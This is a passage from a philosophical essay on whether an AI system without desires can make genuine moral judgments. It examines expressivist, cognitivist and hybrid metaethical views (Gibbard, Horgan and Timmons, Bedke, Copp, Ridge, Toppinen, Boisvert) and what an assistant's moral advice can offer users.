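- Torturing animals for fun is wrong.
- If torturing animals for fun is wrong, paying someone to do it is wrong.
- So paying someone to do it is wrong.

The conditional raises the *Frege-Geach problem* for expressivists even when a person says it. She can accept it without disapproving of anything, so "wrong" doesn't seem to express disapproval there. But the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing throughout.

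Blackburn's early reply was that the conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Someone who accepts it disapproves of condemning the torture while tolerating payment for it. Another approach gives moral sentences a special kind of content. *Non-Descriptive Relativism* mentions Gibbard's *hyperplans* as an example. A hyperplan is a complete plan, which settles what to do in every possible situation, and each moral sentence excludes some of these plans. If we consider only the two acts in the argument, there are four possibilities:

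| Torturing animals for fun | Paying someone to do it | Does the plan survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Ruled out | Yes |
| Ruled out | Allowed | No, the conditional excludes it |
| Allowed | Ruled out | No, the opening sentence excludes it |
| Allowed | Allowed | No, the opening sentence excludes it |

The only plan left rules out paying, so the conclusion follows. A computer that plans nothing can eliminate plans in this way, just as it can check whether two orders are compatible without giving either. The system's moral inferences could therefore consist of belief-like states about which attitudes fit together. If the system writes the premises and denies the conclusion, it has made an error about consistency, but none of its own attitudes clash, as they would for a woman who accepted both premises but saw nothing wrong with paying.

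The inverted-commas reading can't explain these inferences. Suppose people call the torture wrong, and also accept that if it is wrong, paying for it is wrong. They may still not call paying for it wrong, because people often fail to draw the consequences of their views. If a system regularly draws moral conclusions that follow from people's views but that nobody has drawn yet, it must be doing more than reporting what people say.

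It is also doubtful that consistency between moral judgments is the same as consistency between plans. In one of Margaret Shea's examples, Claire should drive to the hospital to visit her uncle. But whenever she drives there, she gives in to temptation and goes to the spa next door instead, so arguably she should stay at home and phone him. She can't do both, so Gibbard has to call it incoherent to judge that she should do each. Some moral philosophers accept both judgments and others reject one, but Shea objects that a theory of what moral judgments *are* shouldn't settle their dispute. A system whose inferences tracked only which plans can be carried out together would take a side in this dispute without having considered it.

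### Moral beliefs that do not describe

In *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism* (2000), Horgan and Timmons agree with expressivists that moral judgments don't describe moral facts, but they hold that these judgments are genuine beliefs. Moral judgments rest on reasons, combine with other beliefs in inferences, and can't be adopted at will. Horgan and Timmons explain how a belief could fail to describe by distinguishing two kinds of commitment. On their account, the belief that Bertie will mail a parcel and the belief that he ought to mail it have the same core content, that Bertie mail the parcel. The first is an *is-commitment* towards this content, and the second is an *ought-commitment*.

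Horgan and Timmons's view seems to block the argument that a system without desires can't make moral judgments, since it denies that moral judgments are desires. They say that moral judgments typically dispose people to act without the help of any existing desire. A system would therefore not need a general desire to be good in order for its moral judgments to motivate it, and "typically" allows for some judgments that don't motivate.

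But if Bertie forgets the parcel, that doesn't make it a mistake to think he ought to have mailed it. An ought-commitment is supposed to guide what is done rather than match it. It therefore has the direction of fit of a desire towards its core content, even if it resembles belief in other ways. So the view helps a system that has commitments about how to act but no cravings or feelings, but not a purely representational system, which could have is-commitments but no ought-commitments.

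*Cognitivist Expressivism and the Nature of Belief* objects that belief is essentially a kind of descriptive representation, so a state that doesn't describe anything isn't a belief. If this is right, calling ought-commitments "beliefs" gives no reason to expect them in a system that has only ordinary beliefs.

The later version of the view also requires a certain kind of experience. In *Gripped by authority*, Horgan and Timmons (2018) hold that moral judgments are a distinct kind of state, neither factual beliefs nor desires, whose character includes a felt authority. They discuss Clive, a composer in Ian McEwan's novel *Amsterdam*, who sees a man attacking a woman but slips away to save a melody he has just thought of. On their reading, Clive experiences her need for help as an authoritative reason to intervene, and later feels ashamed. A system could also make a moral judgment and fail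 to act on it, but it would have to experience something like the pull Clive felt. Whether it can feel anything therefore matters again, as it did for Ayer.

### Judgments that are supposed to motivate

Bedke (2008), in *Moral judgment purposivism*, weakens the link between judgment and motivation in a different way. He holds that a purpose of moral judgments is to motivate, in the way that the purpose of a heart is to pump blood. A judgment that fails to motivate can still be a moral judgment, but it is defective. His view concerns judgments about what one ought to do oneself, so the relevant sentence for our system would be "I ought not to help anyone torture animals". On his view, an amoralist who lives among ordinary people makes genuine but defective moral judgments.

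Bedke also imagines a distant community called Amoralsville, which resembles a model trained on text in many ways. Its dictator punishes roughly the acts we consider immoral, and the residents behave well only out of fear and self-interest. They pick up our radio broadcasts, learn our moral words, and apply them correctly. Talking about morality becomes a fad, but no moral claim has ever motivated anyone there. Bedke concludes that the residents don't make even defective moral judgments, because nothing in their history gave the relevant mental states the purpose of motivating.

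Someone could reply that a language model is more like the isolated amoralist, because it is in constant contact with people whose moral judgments move them. Bedke quotes Blackburn's remark that people can know what is right and not care, but that such cases are "parasitic" on a normal connection between ethics and motivation. The model's moral talk certainly depends on ours. But a human amoralist also inherits a psychology that evolved partly to turn moral judgments into action, whereas the model learned from the words that people with this psychology produced. Culture may have given those words the function of moving people, but public sentences can have that function without the model's internal states having it.

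Training might still give an internal state the right function, since Bedke allows for purposes that come from design as well as evolution. Suppose that some state is active whenever a system writes that it ought not to help with cruelty. Its function depends on why training kept it:

- **It helped to predict text.** Any effect on the system's conduct played no part in its selection, so it has no function of motivating.
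- **It earned reward by producing the right sentence.** Its function is to produce that sentence, which the system could do while helping with cruelty in other ways.
- **It earned reward by making the system refuse to help.** Its function is at least partly to guide conduct, which is close to what Bedke requires.

Bedke adds that the judgment must belong to a social practice whose purpose is partly to influence individuals towards typically moral behaviour. Developers who reward a system for refusing to help with cruelty are arguably extending such a practice to it. However, one state might produce the sentence and another the refusal. A researcher could test this by suppressing the state that produces the sentence and checking whether the refusals stop too.

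If they do, and training kept the state because it guided conduct, then the state is directive by the function criterion and the system isn't purely representational. Bedke's view therefore matters most for a system whose motivation has broken down. Suppose the developers later retrain the system to obey every request. It still writes that it ought not to help with cruelty, but the state behind the sentence no longer affects anything else the system does. This state is not a desire by the persistence criterion, but on Bedke's view it could still be a malfunctioning moral judgment.

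Bedke discusses a parallel human case from Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele. On the planet Alpha, where people evolved to want to do what they ought, a catastrophe leaves everyone too listless to care. They seem to go on making moral judgments, but Bedke wonders whether we would still say this if the listlessness lasted and the judgments' old function became less apparent. Retraining could produce this change much faster, because it can replace a state's old function with a new one.

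### Two proposals about AI

Few philosophers have applied these theories to AI directly. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that expressivism and standard cognitivism both seem ill-suited to the moral judgments of future AI systems. Lu considers systems with an ethics of their own, which requires the ability to reason morally, have moral intentions, and reflect on and revise their moral frameworks. A system could do all of this without emotions or desires, so Lu doubts that its judgments would express such states. It also need not have beliefs "in human sense", so standard cognitivism might not apply either.

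Lu considers treating an AI's moral sentences as commands or wishes, so that "Genocide is morally wrong" would be a command not to commit genocide or a wish that nobody commits it. But both theories use mental states to explain what makes a sentence a command or an assertion, so we would still have to ask what mental states the system has.

The objection to expressivism is strong against versions based on emotion or desire, but much weaker against Gibbard's. Lu describes a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits an agent to acting for a moral reason. A system that met Lu's conditions would therefore have plans, and Gibbard takes moral judgments to be plans. The objection to cognitivism also seems hasty, since a cognitivist can say that a state with the right role is enough, even if it differs from human belief in other ways.

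Lu denies that existing language models reason morally, however satisfying their answers, because they predict tokens and can't derive for themselves the principles they should follow. But producing tokens one at a time doesn't establish that a model can't reason morally. We would need to see whether it can derive and defend principles that its training didn't supply.

Frank and Klincewicz ask which theory would make it easiest to build an AI that makes moral judgments. They choose a combination of antirealism, cognitivism and externalism, on which there need be no mind-independent moral facts and moral judgments are beliefs that need not motivate. The nearest familiar theory is fictionalism, the view that moral claims are systematically mistaken but worth continuing to make. If internalism is true, engineers also have to build an AI that can be motivated by its moral judgments, and Frank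 and Klincewicz find it mysterious what motivation would be for an AI. They acknowledge that a theory can be easy to implement and still be wrong about morality.

In *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (2018), Klincewicz and Frank discuss AI systems that give moral advice. If there are mind-independent moral facts, an ideal adviser would be like a "moral microscope" that reveals facts people can't see unaided. If there are none, it would be more like an "automated food critic", whose sophisticated opinions are ultimately matters of taste. They ask why, in that case, anyone should follow its advice instead of their own intuitions.

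A system without desires would be like a food critic who had read every review but couldn't taste anything. Such a critic could still help a diner by predicting which dishes she would enjoy, noticing that her complaint about one dish applies equally to another, and warning her that the mushrooms are poisonous. Similarly, a moral adviser without desires could tell a user how much pain an animal feels, or point out that her views about dogs and pigs conflict. If she comes to disapprove of something as a result, and expressivism is true, then she, not the adviser, has made the moral judgment.

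### A fact about the system or a reason to doubt expressivism

A confident expressivist can accept that the system writes moral sentences but judges nothing to be wrong. Someone who is confident that the system does make moral judgments can conclude instead that moral judgments are not desire-like attitudes. The system applies "wrong" to new cases, gives reasons, and corrects itself when it finds a contradiction. If a person did all this, we would not ask what she wanted before saying that she had moral views.

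The expressivist can reply that fluent use of moral words doesn't prove that a speaker makes moral judgments. The residents of Amoralsville use them fluently too. We attribute moral views to a fluent person because, in humans, fluency usually comes with the relevant attitudes, and we can't assume this of a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on fluency alone, but it isn't evidence for expressivism, because a cognitivist can also require more than fluency, such as a belief-like state about wrongness that guides the system's answers.

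Bedke cites a study by Shaun Nichols, who described a psychopath who hurts others, acknowledges that this is wrong, and doesn't care. Most participants said that the psychopath really did understand that it was wrong. This is some evidence from ordinary usage against interpreting every unmoved speaker in the inverted-commas way. But the participants were considering a human with plenty of other desires, so we can't infer what they would say about a machine with none.

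The conclusion also applies beyond morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most non-cognitivists today extend their account to evaluative judgments in general, including judgments of rationality. On this view, a system without desires could calculate the risk of ignoring a fire alarm, but could not judge that ignoring it would be irrational. Some people will find this harder to accept than the conclusion about torture, since a system could seemingly assess reasons without wanting anything.

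Gregory has an objection to conativism that doesn't depend on intuitions about machines. If I judge that I ought to go to Sweden, I am presumably at least a little inclined to go. But I can judge that *you* ought to go without being in favour of it, and I might much prefer that you stay. If I can genuinely make this judgment without any desire-like attitude, then conativism is false of human beings, and a lack of such attitudes doesn't by itself prevent a system from making moral judgments. Gibbard would answer that I do have a relevant attitude, a plan to go to Sweden if I am ever in your position. The argument that a system without desires can't make moral judgments works only if this answer, or another like it, is right about people.

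## What it expresses if a hybrid view is true

Hybrid views seem well suited to a system without desires. Pure expressivism implies that such a system does not judge anything to be wrong when it writes "Torturing animals for fun is wrong". On a hybrid view, it might have the belief that forms part of the judgment and lack only the attitude.

How much of a moral judgment the system has depends on which hybrid view is true. Some views make the attitude part of the judgment, so a speaker without the attitude hasn't made the judgment. Others attach the attitude to the word "wrong", so a speaker without it may judge correctly but misuse the word. Hybrid views also disagree about whether a speaker can have the belief without the attitude. On some, what she believes when she calls something wrong depends on what she approves of, so if she approves of nothing, she has no such belief.

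### When the attitude belongs to the word

David Copp, one of the critics of direction of fit discussed earlier, calls his view *realist-expressivism*. In *Realist-Expressivism* (Copp, 2001), he claims that moral thoughts are beliefs about how things are and that moral sentences also express attitudes. As Fletcher explains the view in *Hybrid Views in Meta-ethics* (2014), "X is wrong" literally means that the ideal moral code of the relevant society prohibits X. By using the word "wrong", the speaker also implies that she subscribes to the relevant moral standard. The ideal code is roughly the one that would best enable the society's members to live together.

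The implication is supposed to work like the one carried by the word "but". "Luisa is rich but honest" is true in the same circumstances as "Luisa is rich and honest", though it also implies a contrast. Philosophers call this a *conventional implicature*, something a word implies by convention without affecting whether the sentence is true. Someone who sees no contrast between wealth and honesty can believe everything that makes the sentence true, though "but" is the wrong word for them to use.

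On Copp's account, a system without desires could have a complete moral belief. It might correctly conclude that the ideal code prohibits torturing animals for fun. But it would lack a moral policy, which is a kind of general intention, such as to avoid wrongdoing. In a later account (2018), Copp holds that moral beliefs have the same basic nature as ordinary factual beliefs, but that their role is to combine with moral policies and motivate action when all goes well. The system's moral beliefs would have no policies to combine with.

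Copp also thinks it is inappropriate to call something morally wrong unless one disapproves of wrongdoing, so in his view the system would be misusing the word. Fletcher finds this too strict. "Luisa is rich but honest, not that there's any contrast" misuses "but". "Tax avoidance is wrong. Not that I care about morality" is surprising but misuses no words, much like "Eating beef on Friday violates Catholic doctrine. Not that I care about Catholic doctrine." Fletcher recommends judging such sentences in settings that explain why someone indifferent to morality would talk about it. A user's moral question puts a chat assistant in such a setting, so the charge of misuse is weaker against the assistant than against an amoralist who makes the same remark unprompted.

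Copp replies that the disclaimer makes it unreasonable to think the speaker means to convey that she cares, but that she still misuses the word. He also suggests avoiding the implication by saying that the act has the property people ascribe by calling it "morally wrong". An assistant could adopt this wording. Fletcher objects that listeners would hear it either as a report that people believe the act is wrong, or as an odd way of calling it wrong.

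*Value and Implicature* (Finlay, 2005) argues that it is more plausible that hearers infer the attitude from the conversation than that the word carries it by convention. Fletcher gives a simpler explanation. Most people care about morality to some extent, and most people's moral remarks reflect what they think, so we reasonably infer that someone who calls an act wrong cares about morality. If either explanation is right, the system uses the word properly. It might mislead a hearer who takes it for a person, but a hearer who knows it has no desires has no reason to infer an attitude.

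### When the attitude belongs to the judgment

Michael Ridge's *ecumenical expressivism* makes the attitude part of the judgment itself. Carr's *Ecumenical Expressivism Ecumenicized* describes the version in Ridge's *Impassioned Belief* (2014), on which a normative judgment relates two states. One is a *normative perspective*, a fairly stable set of policies for accepting some standards of practical reasoning and ruling out others. The other is a belief about the standards that the perspective does not rule out, which Ridge calls "admissible". Someone who judges that torturing animals for fun is wrong has such a perspective and believes that every admissible standard ranks such torture very low.

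A purely representational system has no policies, so it can't make this judgment, whatever it believes. Its sentence still expresses the judgment in one sense. Toppinen and Venesmaa, in *Unified (Enough) Metasemantics for Expressivists*, quote Ridge's definition, on which a sentence expresses a state if linguistic conventions make anyone who asserts it liable for being in that state. Someone who signs a loan agreement is liable for the money whether or not she has any, and a system that asserts the torture sentence likewise takes on a commitment it can't meet.

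The policies that Ridge and Copp describe, like Gibbard's plans, need not involve feeling, so a system without feelings could still have the attitude that either view requires.

Teemu Toppinen's *relational expressivism* gives the attitude and the belief equal importance. Suppose Alex opposes whatever fails to maximise happiness, and believes that torturing animals for fun fails to do so. Blue opposes whatever violates Kant's categorical imperative, and believes that such torture does so. Their attitudes and beliefs differ, but each believes that such torture has the property he or she opposes. According to Toppinen and Venesmaa, a moral sentence expresses this shared relation. In *Believing in Expressivism*, Toppinen (2013) describes it as a higher-order state of having desire-like states and non-normative beliefs of certain kinds. A system with no desires could share both Alex's and Blue's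 beliefs about torture, but it would not be in the state that the sentence expresses, because it would oppose nothing.

The system could still use the same words properly to report what some standard requires. Toppinen and Venesmaa point out that people do this all the time. A lawyer can tell a client that he has to report a liability without either of them giving the law any weight in deciding what to do. "One ought not to eat peas with a spoon" can express only a belief about etiquette. Toppinen and Venesmaa think "ought" has the same meaning in these uses as in moral advice, although it expresses a different kind of state. A questioner can check whether a system is using "wrong" in this way by asking it by what standard the torture is wrong. If the system names a standard and says it is only reporting what that standard requires, it has not claimed to have an attitude.

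As Schroeder explains, Daniel Boisvert compares moral words to pejoratives, which describe people and also convey contempt for them. This makes his view sound like Copp's, except that he also holds that "Max believes that stealing is wrong" attributes to Max every state that "Stealing is wrong" expresses, including the attitude. If a system had the whole descriptive belief about torture but lacked the attitude, it would therefore be false to say that it believes torture is wrong.

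Schroeder doubts that the comparison with pejoratives supports this. If one politician complains about "the damn Republicans" and a Republican reports the complaint in the same words, the Republican seems to express his own irritation. If "wrong" behaves like "damn", a user who says "The assistant believes that torture is wrong" expresses her own attitude and may attribute only a belief to the assistant. Schroeder suggests "but" may be a better model for Boisvert, because when we report that Marv said Shaq is huge but agile, we seem to attribute the contrast between size and agility to Marv.

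### Whether the belief can exist without the attitude

Ridge's earlier (2006) account makes the content of the belief depend on the speaker's attitude. Schroeder illustrates it with the sentence "That knife is good". A speaker who approves of serrated knives expresses that approval and the belief that the knife is serrated, while one who approves of blunt knives expresses the belief that it is blunt. A speaker who approves of no property in knives might know that this one is serrated, but she would have no approval to make that belief a belief that the knife is good.

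In the version Ridge preferred, the speaker approves of a certain kind of ideal observer, and her moral beliefs are about what that observer would want. For example, she might believe that the observer would want nobody to torture. A system that approves of no observer has no such belief to express. It could believe that a kind observer would want torture to stop and that a cruel one wouldn't, but on Ridge's account neither is the belief that torture is wrong.

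The 2014 version leads to a slightly different result. It uses "admissible" descriptively, to mean only that the speaker's perspective doesn't rule a standard out. Suppose there are just three standards. One prohibits all cruelty, one permits cruelty that gives somebody pleasure, and one permits everything. A woman whose policies rule out the two permissive standards can truly believe that every admissible standard prohibits torturing animals for fun. For a system with no policies, all three standards are admissible, and two of them permit the torture. If it believed that every admissible standard prohibited the torture, its belief would be false. One could say instead that "admissible" doesn't apply to a system without a perspective, but then the system doesn't have the belief at all.

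Copp's account has no such problem, because what the ideal moral code prohibits doesn't depend on the speaker's feelings. According to *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, Copp and Boisvert hold that a moral judgment is true exactly when its belief component is true, while Ridge denies this. On Copp's view, we can therefore assess whether the system's sentence is true without knowing anything about the system's attitudes.

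The table shows how each view applies to a purely representational system that is well informed about animals and people and that asserts the torture sentence as its own view.

| View | Is the belief present? | Which attitude is absent? | What is wrong with the utterance? | What may an informed hearer infer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge (2006) | No. No approved observer fixes its content. | Approval of an ideal observer | The system has neither of the states that the sentence expresses. | Nothing about wrongness |
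| Ridge (2014) | No, unless the system falsely believes that every standard prohibits torture. | A normative perspective | The system is liable for a judgment it hasn't made. | At most, what particular standards say |
| Toppinen | Yes, as ordinary beliefs about torture | Opposition to acts with some property | The system is liable for a relational state it isn't in. | That torture has whatever property the system cites, such as causing pain |
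| Copp | Yes | A moral policy | The sentence may be true, but the word implies a commitment the system lacks. | That the ideal moral code prohibits torture |
| Boisvert | Yes | The attitude that "wrong" conveys | The sentence may be true, but the system doesn't count as believing that torture is wrong. | That torture has the property "wrong" describes |
| Conversational views | Yes | Caring about morality | Nothing, though it may mislead someone who takes the system for a person. | The literal content of the sentence, but no attitude |

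An "informed hearer" is someone who knows that the system has no desires and who has good reason to think that its factual beliefs are reliable.

### One attitude for every sentence and speaker

Hybrid theorists hope that the belief component will explain why moral arguments are valid, but Schroeder argues that it explains only part of this. In the earlier argument from the wrongness of torturing animals for fun to the wrongness of paying someone to do it, anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion has inconsistent beliefs. But accepting the conclusion also requires an attitude. If that attitude is disapproval of paying for torture, it is unclear why accepting the premises should commit anyone to having it.

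Schroeder thinks the most promising answer is that someone who accepts the premises already has the attitude. Every sentence containing "wrong" would then express the same general attitude, such as a desire not to do anything with a certain property, K. Most hybrid theorists accept something like this. It follows that "Torturing animals for fun is not wrong" and "If tax avoidance is wrong, Francesco will be angry" both express the desire too.

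If the attitude is also part of the judgment, a system without desires can't judge that torture is wrong, that it isn't wrong, or even that something would follow if it were wrong. This may be so even if the system is sure that torture has property K. So if an assistant doesn't judge torture to be wrong, it doesn't follow that it finds torture acceptable. Copp's view has milder consequences. In his earlier work, the convention applied only to sentences entailing that something has a moral property, so the system could make the conditional remark about Francesco without misusing a word.

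Schroeder also objects to letting the attitude vary between speakers, as Ridge's early account does. On that account, Jeremy might express approval of an observer who maximises happiness, while Immanuel might express approval of one who follows Kant. Schroeder asks how the same sentence could express both attitudes. The rule for using it would have to be something like "Assert this only if you approve of the observer you approve of", and an audience couldn't work out from that which observer the speaker approves of.

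One might reply that the audience at least learns that the speaker approves of some observer or other. Relational expressivism develops a similar idea. Jeremy and Immanuel have different attitudes but can be in the same relational state, so the rule for using the sentence can require every speaker to be in that state. A speaker can also break this rule, and a system without desires does so when it uses the sentence.

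If the belief varies between speakers too, it becomes difficult to report what anyone said. Suppose Jeremy says that lying to save a friend's life is not wrong, expressing the belief that such a lie does not fail to maximise happiness. Immanuel thinks the lie is wrong and concludes that Jeremy said something untrue. His conclusion seems to follow, but Immanuel uses "wrong" to express a belief about Kant's principle, which Jeremy said nothing about. The problem would be worse for a system that approves of nothing, because its use of "wrong" would have no content of its own. Users could only supply content from their own moral outlooks, so two users with different outlooks would attribute different claims to the same sentence.

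### Whether the belief alone is just cognitivism

If a system can have the whole moral belief without the attitude, a hybrid view may seem to be cognitivism with an extra rule about words. Schroeder illustrates this worry with an imaginary plain cognitivist who copies a hybrid theorist's account of what moral sentences describe. This cognitivist adds that nearly everyone happens to want to avoid doing wrong, but denies that moral sentences express this desire. He can explain why people tend to act on new moral conclusions as well as the hybrid theorist can. Like Copp and Boisvert, he must also say what property wrongness is and how anyone finds out about it.

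Copp can accept much of this, since his 2018 paper defends a view on which moral judgments are beliefs and need not motivate. He adds that moral beliefs have a role in guiding action that most factual beliefs lack. A system trained only to predict text might represent what the ideal code prohibits without that representation having any such role. Copp would then have to decide whether the system had a moral belief or only a belief about a code.

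The worry is more serious for Boisvert. His view makes it a necessary truth that people who believe stealing is wrong have some motivation not to steal, but this depends entirely on his claim about what "believes" attributes. If Schroeder is right to doubt that claim, the system can believe that torture is wrong after all, and Boisvert's conclusion about the system becomes much like Copp's.

Ridge and Toppinen can reject the comparison with cognitivism, because neither thinks that the belief component is a moral judgment by itself. But they then lose what seemed attractive about hybrid views in this case. Believing that torture causes pain does not earn the system partial credit for a moral judgment, since a pure expressivist could also allow it that belief.

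### Moral claims that begin with "if"

Assistants often give moral advice conditionally, by telling a user what follows if Kant or the utilitarians are right. Carr argues that Ridge's 2014 account has trouble with such sentences. Her example is a speaker who is sure that lying is sometimes permissible but sincerely says "If Kant is right, then lying is always wrong". Carr tries three ways of stating the belief that this sentence expresses:

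- **If Kant is right, every standard admissible to the speaker prohibits lying.** This is what Ridge's method gives, but her perspective permits some lies, and whether Kant is right doesn't change it.
- **Every admissible standard says that if Kant is right, lying is prohibited.** Her standards would then have to make the permissibility of lying depend on what Kant believed, which they need not do.
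- **Kant believed something such that all admissible standards that include it prohibit lying.** Her perspective has already ruled out every standard that includes Kant's view, so this is true only trivially. "If Kant is right, skateboarding is always wrong" would be equally true.

Carr suggests that the "if" clause might instead restrict attention to Kantian standards. For this to work, those standards must still be available to a speaker who rejects Kant's view, so Ridge would have to revise his account.

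The third reading works even for a system that has ruled out no standards, so that all of them, including Kant's, are still admissible. The standards that include Kant's view all prohibit lying, but they don't all prohibit skateboarding, so the sentence about lying is true and the one about skateboarding is false. The system can have an accurate belief about what follows from Kant's view, even though it has no accurate belief of the kind that Ridge requires for "Lying is wrong". That belief doesn't give the system a normative perspective, so its conditional sentence still doesn't express a full normative judgment. Ridge might say that such sentences express a merely simulated perspective, though Carr thinks that her human speaker is making a genuine normative judgment.

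### What a user can take from the advice

Suppose an assistant without desires tells a user that eating octopus is wrong. On Copp's view, the user can treat this as a factual claim about what the ideal moral code prohibits. If she has good evidence that the assistant is reliable about morality, she has some reason to believe the claim, and her own moral policy can then motivate her not to eat octopus.

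Schroeder describes a man, Al, who reasons in a similar way. Al wants to avoid doing anything that is K, and he believes that stealing is K. When he concludes that murder is also K, he becomes motivated not to murder, although his basic desire hasn't changed. An assistant could supply such a conclusion to a user who already has the desire. It would be less help to someone who didn't care about K, because she could accept everything it told her and remain unmoved.

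The same advice is useful on Boisvert's view, but the user has to describe it carefully. She can argue that the assistant believes eating octopus has the property that "wrong" describes and that its beliefs are usually true, but not that it believes eating octopus is wrong, because it doesn't have that belief in Boisvert's sense. To accept the moral conclusion, she must also have the attitude herself.

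On Ridge's and Toppinen's views, the assistant has no moral judgment for her to rely on. It can still tell her what her own perspective implies, because claims about which standards she accepts are descriptive. If she has ruled out every standard that permits causing serious pain for a minor pleasure, the assistant can explain what octopuses probably feel and point out that her remaining standards prohibit eating them. She can check this by asking which of her standards it means. Her perspective may be bad, but the assistant can't judge that it is. It can only tell her what people with other standards would object to.

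Ridge does allow the assistant to judge that her choices are irrational. He treats rationality as a matter of whether a person's beliefs, intentions and actions fit together, unlike the non-cognitivists who extend their account to rationality. So a system without desires could judge that her plan defeats its own purpose. Carr doubts that rationality is purely descriptive. She suggests that couples who quarrel about money sometimes disagree fundamentally about how much risk-aversion is rational, and that expressivism may be attractive here too. If Carr is right, the assistant can't make judgments of rationality either.
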